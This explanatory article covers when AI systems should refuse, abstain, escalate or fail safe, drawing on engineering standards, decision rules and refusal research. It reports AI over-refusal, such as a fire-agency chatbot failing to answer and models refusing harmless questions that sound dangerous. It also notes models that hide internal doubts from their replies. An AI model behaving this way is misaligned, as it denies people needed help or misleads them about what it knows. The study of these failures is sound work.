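# When AI systems should refuse, escalate or fail safe: requirements for different settings

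## What refusal, escalation and fail-safe behaviour are

When an AI system should not carry on as normal, it can refuse a request, escalate the decision to a person or body with authority to act, or fail safe by moving to a condition that limits harm. These ideas come partly from safety engineering, where designers have long planned for machine failures, and partly from the much newer practice of training language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to refuse some requests. The right response depends on the setting, because stopping is harmless in some places but can kill people in others.

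An emergency can make both a mistaken refusal and a wrong answer more harmful. Suppose a county planner asks an AI system which road the residents of a canyon should use if a fire comes from the north. If the system declines, the planner uses last year's traffic study instead and loses an hour. If the system declines the same question from a resident who can see smoke coming over the ridge, the resident may pick a road that the fire has already closed, or stay put and wait for better advice. A wrong answer is also worse during the fire, because colleagues will check the planner's draft but nobody will check the resident's choice of road. Comparing the two harms requires a separate calculation.

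In May and June 2025, the Californian news organisation CalMatters tested the public chatbot run by Cal Fire, the state's fire agency. The bot could not provide information about evacuation orders. When asked about an "evacuation kit", it listed items to pack, but questions about a "go bag" or a "fire preparedness kit" produced only a link to the agency's preparedness site, sometimes with a message that the bot was not sure. It also gave a six-day-old containment figure for one fire. CalMatters found no invented answers in its tests. Most of the faults were failures to answer, which can do more harm during a wildfire than in an office.

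Refusals can also cause problems for military users. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Outright refusals were rare, but they tended to fall on high-stakes questions, such as when a unit may engage or how it should handle detainees. The researchers write that in such cases "refusal is not benign". The test used written questions and mostly small or older models, so it shows where refusals occur but not how much harm they would do in the field.

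### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines all or part of a request | A chatbot declines to explain how to start a forest fire |
| Abstention | The system refuses because it is too unsure of its answer | A chatbot without current road data declines to name an open road |
| Escalation | The system passes a decision or a warning to a person or body with authority to act | A phone assistant transfers a caller who reports smoke to a dispatcher |
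| Fallback | What the system does when it cannot continue normally | A map service loses its traffic feed and shows the county's fixed evacuation map |
| Safe state | A condition in which the system can remain without unacceptable risk | A train stands still behind a red signal |
| Fail-safe | A failure leads to a safe state | A railway signal turns red when its wire breaks |
| Fail-operational | An essential function keeps running after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous | An aircraft flies on after one of its engines fails |

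Researchers use these words differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models that decline to answer, calls every refusal an abstention, including the refusal of a harmful request. The narrower sense of abstention, declining because of uncertainty, is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Better information resolves uncertainty but does not make a request for help with arson acceptable.

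Fail-safe design also assumes that a safe state exists. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its designers give it several engines with separate controls and fuel supplies. Whether a chatbot has a safe state depends on who relies on it. Silence is a good safe state for a tool that drafts plans, but a poor one for a tool that residents consult while a fire approaches.

### Four reasons for not carrying on

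A system may have to stop before completing a task because the request is harmful, the system is unsure or lacks authority, or something has broken.

A harmful request usually calls for a refusal or a safe completion, which is a reply that gives whatever help is safe and leaves out the harmful part. For example, a model asked how embers set houses alight can explain how to clear gutters and brush without giving instructions for arson. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, models should follow instructions except in categories that require one of these two responses. However, a request can involve a harmful subject without being harmful itself. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of eight language models, found signs that disclosing suicidal thoughts can trigger a generic refusal, even though breaking off the conversation may be the wrong thing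 to do.

When a system is uncertain, it should abstain and then use a fallback. The simplest way to decide when to abstain is to set a threshold. Suppose a model scores whether a road is open, with φ(x) positive for open and negative for closed. With a threshold t, the system reports "open" when φ(x) is at least t, reports "closed" when φ(x) is −t or lower, and abstains in between. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (2019), a paper on cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control), describes a conventional program or a human operator taking over the case after an abstention.

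The weak point of this method is its confidence score. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that a classifier of this kind treats distance from the boundary between two answers as confidence. That is reasonable where the model has trained on many similar cases. Where it has trained on few or none, the position of the boundary is guesswork, so a case can lie far from it and get a high score for no good reason. Varshney advises sending rare combinations of circumstances to a person whatever the score. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which language models abstain on problems they can solve because the prompt's wording contains some element of uncertainty, or merely because a multiple-choice question offers an extra option.

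A system should escalate decisions it lacks the authority to make. In California, for example, firefighters or other staff on the ground recommend an evacuation, the recommendation moves up the chain of command, and the sheriff issues the order (Fortune, 2025). An AI system that detected the need to evacuate would belong at the bottom of that chain. It could recommend an evacuation, and should pass the recommendation on quickly. It would need no special authority to repeat an order the sheriff had already issued. Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, Issac Sanchez, told CalMatters that it was reasonable to expect the chatbot to answer questions about evacuations.

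When a system breaks down, it needs a fallback that ends in a safe state or, if no safe state is within reach, a fail-operational design that keeps it running despite the fault. A breakdown may be hard to notice. For example, a fire chatbot whose containment figures are six days old still produces fluent replies. A designer who wants it to behave differently has to make the age of the data a trigger, which is an observable condition that requires the system to refuse, escalate or fall back.

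Several reasons can apply at once. The resident's question about the road involves uncertain facts, perhaps a decision that belongs to the sheriff, and possibly a dead data feed. Wen and colleagues offer a formal way to combine some of these reasons. They score each case from 0 to 1 on whether the question has an answer, a(x), on the model's confidence in its reply, c(x,y), and on how well the question and reply fit human values, h(x,y). If any score is 0, the system declines fully, so high confidence cannot make up for harm. If all are 1, it answers. The designer chooses the rule for cases in between. The scheme does not separately consider who has the authority to decide or whether part of the system has failed. That is understandable for a chatbot that only answers questions, but a system in an emergency service would have to check both.

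Users often cannot tell which reason applies. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares safety training across languages, defines a direct refusal as a reply that the model cannot, "in the sense of will not", answer. The reason affects what the resident in the canyon should do next. If the system is unsure, the county's emergency line may have more information. If its data feed is down, asking again in ten minutes may work. If the decision is the sheriff's, the resident should look for the sheriff's order. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

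### Two traditions

Railway signalling is a clear example of fail-safe engineering. In a typical circuit, a relay, which is an electrically operated switch, needs current to show a green light. If a wire breaks or the battery runs down, the relay loses current and the signal shows red, so the train stops even if nobody has noticed the fault. A stray wire can still feed current to the relay and produce a false green, which railway engineers call a wrong-side failure. They guard against it with good insulation and a second circuit that must also be complete before the light can change. Interlocking equipment, which links signals and points, protects a whole junction by preventing any signal from showing "proceed" until the equipment has proved the route safe.

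The dead man's handle stops a train if the driver becomes incapacitated. In a version common in Europe, the driver holds down a pedal or button and has to release it briefly every 30 seconds. A driver who has collapsed onto the pedal will miss the release, which triggers an emergency stop.

Functional safety generalises these devices into a discipline of making sure that the functions on which safety depends work properly, and that their failures do not cause unacceptable harm. Its main international standard for electronic systems, IEC 61508, grades these functions into four safety integrity levels. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that engineers estimate the risk a failure would pose, use it to determine the level, and then choose from the measures the standard lists for that level. Higher risk requires more measures, but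 engineers have some freedom in how to combine them. However, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) notes that the software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, because engineers cannot verify a learned model piece by piece as they can conventional code.

For a language model, the developer decides which requests the model should decline, writes the policy down, and trains the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, that training can never cover every situation, and that a model rarely has access to the user's full circumstances or to the safeguards around it. This last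 limit matters for the evacuation question because the planner and the resident may type exactly the same words.

Safety engineering and language model development start from opposite defaults. A railway signal stays red until the equipment has proved the route safe, whereas a language model answers unless something in the request triggers a refusal, so a fault in detection lets the answer through. Engineers also have to ask whether the stopped state is itself safe, while model developers have often treated a refusal as safe by definition. *PsychoSafe* (2026) observes that current refusal techniques largely reduce safety to a yes-or-no classification. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a stock apology with no explanation or alternative gets a perfect safety score, and only a separate relevance score reflects how unhelpful it is.

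Varshney made an early attempt to link AI refusal to engineering fail-safes, putting a model that declines to predict and hands the case to a person in the same category as fuses, safety valves and dead man's switches. Lawmakers have also borrowed the engineering term. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act mentions "fail-safe plans" for safely interrupting a system's operation.

### What a standard is

Many of the requirements that follow from these ideas appear in technical standards, many of which are published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard is not binding by itself, but a law or contract can make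 it binding by referring to it.

In a standard, modal verbs have fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, and anyone who departs from it cannot claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation and "may" a permission, while drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature. Requirements have to be objectively verifiable, so the drafting rules forbid phrases like "sufficiently strong".

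A rule about process sets out what an organisation has to do, such as train its staff or keep certain records, while a rule about results sets out what the finished product has to achieve in a test. ISO and IEC prefer rules about results where possible. For a table, for example, they say the drafter should specify how much load and movement it must withstand, and let the manufacturer decide whether to give it four wooden legs. They allow exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, where someone may have to inspect the manufacturing itself, and they warn that performance tests can be long and expensive.

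AI standards have tended to focus on process. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute this to the difficulty of testing, since a learned model can pass every trial and still behave unexpectedly in a new situation. However, one published standard on fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous systems, listed in StandICT.eu's catalogue, is meant to provide procedures for measuring how safely a system fails, "on a scale from weak to strong".

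*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, is a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal and "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. An appendix, marked as being for reference, sets out a test in which assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit guards against over-refusal, which is the refusal of requests that the system should have met.

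The same standard contains many process rules, including a duty to train and assess the people who label training data. A provider could meet that duty and still have a model that refuses the wrong things. The numbers also have limits, because they depend on which questions are in the question banks. The first bank has to include incitement to subvert state power as well as violence and discrimination. The second has to cover subjects such as Chinese history, customs and health, but need not include any questions from someone in an emergency. For medical information, psychological counselling, automatic control and other sensitive uses, the standard requires protection "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario" and gives no figure. That wording is unlikely to satisfy the ISO and IEC rule on verifiable requirements.

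## How costs decide between acting, refusing and handing over

If a system abstains when its confidence is too low, someone has to set the threshold. The standard method is Chow's rule, which says the system should act only when the expected cost of an error is below the cost of not acting. C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read characters. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best possible design, and in 1970 he set out the general trade-off between errors and rejections.

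### Chow's rule

Let e be the probability that the system's answer to a given case is wrong, C the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of giving no answer. The derivation takes two lines:

1. In each case, answering has an expected cost of eC, and not answering costs R.
2. The total cost is a sum over cases, so it is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option every time, which means answering when eC < R, or e < R/C.

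*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives a more general version in the same way, but allows any measure of loss instead of a fixed cost per error.

Researchers often set the cost of an error to 1 and write the cost of rejecting a case as c. The system then answers when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. With c at 0.2, a system judging whether a road is open reports "open" when the probability that it is open is above 80%, reports "closed" when it is below 20%, and rejects the case in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability does not matter beyond these thresholds, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. If c is above 0.5, the system never rejects a case, because the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time.

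The cost of rejection can also differ from case to case, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x). The county planner and the resident who sees smoke can therefore need different thresholds, even if they type the same question and the model is equally confident both times.

### When the person can also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to not acting, but in a handover, the person who takes over may also make the wrong decision. Let e be the probability that the system errs, h the probability that the person errs, C the cost of an error, and H the cost of the handover itself, such as the operator's time. Acting has an expected cost of eC and handing over has an expected cost of H + hC, so the system should act when eC < H + hC, or equivalently when e < h + H/C.

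In an invented example with C = 100, H = 2 and h = 1%, a handover costs 2 + 1 = 3, so the threshold is 3%. A system with a 10% chance of error should hand over, because acting has an expected cost of 10. If a surge of calls then adds a delay cost of 30 to every handover, the threshold rises to 33%, and the system should act even though its chance of error is still 10%.

| Invented case | C | H | Threshold | System with a 10% chance of error |
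|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 2 | 3% | Hands over |
| Surge adds delay | 100 | 32 | 33% | Acts |
| Surge adds delay, and errors cost ten times as much | 1,000 | 32 | 4.2% | Hands over |

The last row matters for wildfires, which make both delay and error more harmful. The threshold depends on the ratio of H to C, so a requirement to "answer more readily in an emergency" would suit the second row but be a mistake in the third. An overloaded operator may also make more errors, which would raise h. The operator's error rate, h, has to be measured on the cases the system hands over, which are often harder than average.

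A refusal with no handover leaves the decision with the user. If a resident who gets no answer has a 40% chance of picking a closed road, the refusal has an expected cost of 40 on the scale above, against 10 for an answer from the system. The planner can check a traffic study, so the same refusal might cost 5. With all three options available, the system should choose the cheapest of eC, H + hC and R. (Harmful requests need separate treatment, because there the answer itself does the damage even when it is correct.)

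### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Researchers use the term selective prediction for models that answer some cases and decline others. They judge such a model by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and by its error rate on those cases. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured this for 12 versions of small open language models on 500 factual questions. With a required confidence of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy. At 75% they answered 17% with 82% accuracy, and at 90% they answered 4% with 89% accuracy. A deployer can choose a threshold from results like these without first assigning a cost to every kind of error. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) warns that assigning all those costs may not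 be feasible.

Accuracy over all questions, the figure usually reported, hides this trade-off. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 97% of the questions, getting 20.6% of the full set right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini answered only 37%, getting 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The o4-mini model has the higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer cancels a right one, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. A model that always abstained would score zero, higher than both.

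Selective prediction is based only on the model's chance of error. In learning to defer, developers also train the model to recognise when a person would do better. This requires training cases with both the right answer and a person's recorded decision. The training objective counts the cost of any model error on cases the model keeps, and the handover cost plus the cost of any human error on cases it passes on.

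The two methods can give opposite results. Take C = 100 and H = 2 again, with invented error rates. On a garbled report of smoke, the model has a 20% chance of error and the operator 25%, so the expected cost is 20 if the model keeps the case and 27 if it hands it over. On a question about a road that the operator can see on camera, the model has an 8% chance of error and the operator 1%, so the expected cost is 8 if the model keeps the case and 3 if it hands it over. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the model would hand over the garbled report and keep the road question. A model that had learned to defer would do the reverse. But such a model has learned the habits of particular people from past records, which may no longer apply once the staff change or the camera fails.

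### Calibration and costs

All these calculations depend on a trustworthy value for e. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. Chow assumed that the designer knew the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case.

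Developers can correct overconfidence by comparing a model's confidence scores with its results on labelled examples and rescaling the scores to match. This requires enough examples. For one model, Moon found that a 75% threshold did worse than always abstaining when the correction used 100 labelled questions, but better when it used 200. The correction may also fail on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that ranged from obscure to popular subjects, the models answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and again did worse than always abstaining. When the correction was fitted on the second set and applied to the first, it made the models too cautious. A fire agency that calibrates its chatbot on winter enquiries should expect similar problems in August.

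The costs are often just as uncertain. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity, and that OpenAI's Model Spec only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A ranking is not enough to set a threshold. When the costs are unknown, designers can instead limit how many cases of each class the system may reject, a method described in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018).

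People may also disagree about whose costs count. A developer is much more likely to hear about a chatbot that sent someone down a burning road than about a resident who got no answer and chose badly. If the developer sets the threshold from the complaints it receives, R will look smaller than it is for the resident. An operator with forty calls waiting would give a different figure for H than the system's supplier would.

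### How well language models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion or asked about events after the model's training. Others were unclear or left out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of a drug. Asking for the missing fact counted as abstention. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained, which ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on a set of medical questions.

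Within the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how well models abstained. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes answered despite expressing doubt in their reasoning. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped models with and without this training. Another language model scored the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The tested models, including GPT-4o and o1, are also now old.

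Later tests suggest that the problem persists. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on 6,069 pairs of an image and a robot instruction, in which the right response was to abstain. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction named an object that was not there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant more than one object. Models across the GPT 5.4 family abstained less often at higher reasoning effort. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist, and reports that a model's behaviour on these questions predicts how it will handle rare real concepts.

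Part of the difficulty is that a model's reply may not match its internal signals. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem cannot be solved but leave this out of their replies. Conversely, *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* found that models that wrongly abstained still had the correct answer in their middle layers.

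These benchmarks test whether a model can spot a question that has no good answer. Chow's rule also requires the model to change its behaviour when the costs change. Researchers test this by stating in the prompt that a correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −L. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

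Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that abstention rates hardly changed. They then applied the threshold outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The researchers conclude that models fail to act on their own uncertainty estimates. Another part of the explanation is that the stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points. Even with the correct threshold, all ten models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

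Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which, with one exception, abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The models still did not abstain enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. It helped to have each model answer twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

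Models have a usable confidence signal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention far better than the other factors they tested. When they artificially raised one model's internal confidence signal, it abstained less, and when they lowered the signal, it abstained more. But a model may not apply the threshold in its instructions. Moon notes that in this work GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

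Moon's own experiment separates the effect of wording from the effect of stakes. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models had mostly reacted to the added line, but a deployer who saw only the 91% could mistake this for caution about risk. The main models were small, though eight others of up to 32 billion parameters behaved similarly.

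Training might close the gap. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model with a one-sentence cue that states how much an abstention is worth. In Moon's attempt, a model trained on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on. It should have answered more at the lower threshold. For now, deployers have better control if they apply the threshold in ordinary software outside the model, provided they have enough labelled cases from their own setting to calibrate the scores.

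### The objection that lives have no price

Any fixed threshold for handing over implies a value for C. This is the usual reply to the many people who object that lives and rights cannot be given a numerical value, so nobody should enter them in a formula. Suppose a dispatch centre hands over every case with more than a 3% chance of error, its operators are wrong 1% of the time and each handover takes two minutes. Solving the rule for C gives 2/(0.03 − 0.01) = 100, so the centre is treating one wrong answer as equal to 100 minutes of operators' time.

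The arithmetic is correct, and it also applies to losses other than money or time. During a fire, a wrong answer may endanger some people's lives and a delay may endanger others'. The comparison still applies if we treat a life as priceless. As C grows, H/C shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches h, so the system should act whenever it is less likely than the person to be wrong. If delay also endangers lives, H grows along with C and the ratio matters again.

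The objection is stronger when rights are involved. If a person is entitled to have a human decide their case, an automated decision would not satisfy that entitlement, even if its expected cost were lower. Designers can respect such a right by removing the options that would violate it before they compare costs, as Wen and colleagues' scheme does with harmful replies. Adding up costs can also hide who bears them. With the threshold that gives the lowest total, most of the errors might fall on residents whose language the model handles badly, and preventing that requires a separate limit for each group.

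An implied trade-off also isn't proof that anyone chose it. The dispatch centre may have kept its supplier's default of 3%. Working out the 100 minutes is still useful because it gives the centre's managers a figure they can defend or change.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that a public authority should make this judgement openly by setting an acceptable probability of failure, and that engineers should then test whether a system meets it. Aviation already has such a limit, which allows a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl find no such number in any major framework for regulating AI. But a limit on failures would cover only half of Chow's comparison. A chatbot could meet a limit on wrong answers by giving no answers, so the authority would also have to limit how many answerable questions the chatbot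 may decline.

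## How language models refuse and where they go wrong

A deployer that wants its chatbot to refuse fewer answerable questions first has to find out which part of the system is causing the refusals. The cause may be the developer's written policy, the training that implements that policy, a separate filter, or the deployer's own instructions. The user may see much the same message in each case.

### Four sources of a refusal

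OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks every instruction by authority. Root rules, such as the ban on detailed instructions for making weapons, rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the instructions of the business that builds on the model, the user's requests, and finally guidelines on matters such as tone, which context can override without an explicit instruction. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which is safe when a user asks about explosives but perhaps not when a user asks about an approaching fire.

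The policy takes effect only once the developer trains the model to follow it. The developer shows the model example requests with good replies, and the model learns to produce similar ones. People or other models also compare several replies to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, to generate training material and rank responses. Training can go wrong without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

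A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories, can block a request before it reaches the main model or block the reply before it reaches the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and 2% of the attempts produced only an error message from a safety filter. Safeguards can also differ between products that use the same model. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but Fable, the generally available version, has additional safety measures for capabilities with both harmful and legitimate uses.

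Finally, the deployer can restrict the model through instructions that the user doesn't see. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant in a recipe app declines to give the sports news. OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude to set such limits, trusting that businesses that restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Competition does little to protect people who depend on a public service, since a resident can't switch to another state's fire agency.

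The remedy depends on the source, as these invented cases show:

| Source | Mistaken refusal | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A rule against risky physical advice covers all evacuation routes | The developer, by rewriting the rule |
| Training | A question about backburning resembles training examples about arson | The developer, with better examples |
| Classifier | A filter blocks a question about how fast brush burns | Whoever runs the filter, by adjusting it |
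| Deployer's instructions | The agency has limited the chatbot to advice on preparedness | The deployer, by editing the instructions |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under the Model Spec, a model should never question users about their intent to decide whether to help. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should answer, but it should refuse if the user says the figure is for building the bomb. Although the geometry is in school textbooks, OpenAI reasons that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

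OpenAI also wants models to be open about what they leave out. For example, if a deployer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI counts both a bare refusal and an unexplained answer in kilometres as violations. Where local law forces an omission that the Model Spec would not require, each reply should state what type of information is missing and why.

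However, the general rule against misleading users is only a default, which a deployer can override with an explicit instruction. In an example that OpenAI approves, a company tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and the chatbot claims not to be sure. A public authority that wanted every refusal to be visible would therefore have to require it of deployers as well as developers.

These rules come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and revised the document again on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's summary of the August changes covers teenagers, false premises and the new section on capabilities and limits, and lists no change to the rules on refusing.

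Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on principles than on rigid rules, although it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. The essay *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes its passage on declining. Anthropic wants Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude should not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is the best available. It may keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent, but it must be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

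The two companies differ mainly over reasons. OpenAI asks for a brief explanation in most cases, while Anthropic leaves this to Claude's judgement.

### From yes-or-no refusal to safe completion

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gave "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to a request for shoplifting tips. From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI trained its models to prefer safe completions in most cases, and it updated the Model Spec to match in September 2025. The model must now briefly explain why it can't answer in full, then give as much permissible help as it can. For example, if a user wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline to help with the forgery but offer to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision. OpenAI treats a bare refusal of that request as a violation of the spec. It keeps bare refusals for cases such as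 a user who states an illegal purpose.

The change matters most when the model can't tell who is asking. A shopkeeper and a thief may both ask how shoplifters work, and a model that can only answer or refuse must help both or refuse both. With a safe completion, it can describe the common methods without explaining how to carry them out, so a wrong guess about the user does less damage. But an honest user may need the missing detail, and a dishonest one still gets more than a refusal would give.

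Li and colleagues found that 92% of refusals from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave no reason. By GPT-5.3, OpenAI's refusals had moved away from apologies and towards moral judgements and suggested alternatives. Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals included some substantive alternative help, and 55% offered to help with another topic or task. The researchers recorded whether alternative help was present but not its quality. In OpenAI's own tests, published in March 2026, its newer models followed the Model Spec more closely overall, though OpenAI notes that part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules.

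### Errors in both directions

In Li and colleagues' test, the models complied with 21% of the harmful requests, 17% in full and 4% in part. The rate ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to 38% for the Chinese model Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on. The prompts came from an existing safety benchmark and from real conversations. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified the replies, and its judgments of whether a model had complied matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies.

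Some of the 21% of replies counted as failures may be what the developers intended. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, and OpenAI tells its models to give information on medical, legal and financial questions, with a short disclaimer. Llama's low score is also hard to interpret, because a model that refused everything would score 0%. A test needs to include harmless questions too, as China's national standard does, to distinguish caution from good judgement.

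*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) examines how training produces false refusals. For example, a model that has learned to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" may also refuse "How do I blow up a balloon?" Kim and Kim suspected that the cause was the stock sentence that opens most refusals in training data, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". Because the same sentence follows many different harmful requests, a model can learn to link it to words like "blow up" rather than to the harm.

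To test this, they trained models with no earlier safety training, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and changed only the form of the refusals. They then measured how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions each model answered fully, and how many harmful requests it complied with. The ranges below cover two sets of harmless questions and two sets of harmful requests.

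| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful met | Mistral-7B: harmless answered | Mistral-7B: harmful met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39–41% | 2% | 49–55% | 0–1% |
| Explanation, then stock sentence | 54–60% | 2–4% | 60% | 2–3% |
| Explanation only | 60–71% | 2–6% | 75–77% | 4–6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 72–80% | 4–5% | 83–85% | 6–8% |

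Removing the stock sentence reduced false refusals in both models, and explanations that named the requested act reduced them further. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, but the Mistral model went from complying with at most 1% of harmful requests to 6–8%. If it received 1,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous for every 100 harmful requests, going from the first row to the last would mean about 320 fewer harmless questions refused and six or seven more harmful requests met. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the harmful requests are for. The researchers trained these small models themselves, so the percentages are not estimates for current commercial chatbots, but they show that the wording of training examples can cause over-refusal.

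A model can also over-refuse because it applies a principle too broadly. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd.

### Kinds of refusal and how people react to them

Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into four groups: requests that break a safety or content policy, requests beyond the model's capabilities, requests too vague or incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. To cover these groups, the study used 11 sets of prompts built from four benchmarks. In the models studied, safety refusals produced internal activity patterns that were more like one another than like the patterns for refusals over missing abilities or missing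 information.

The groups need different replies. If a resident asks "Which way out?" without giving a location, the chatbot should ask where they are, because a message about safety policy would mislead them.

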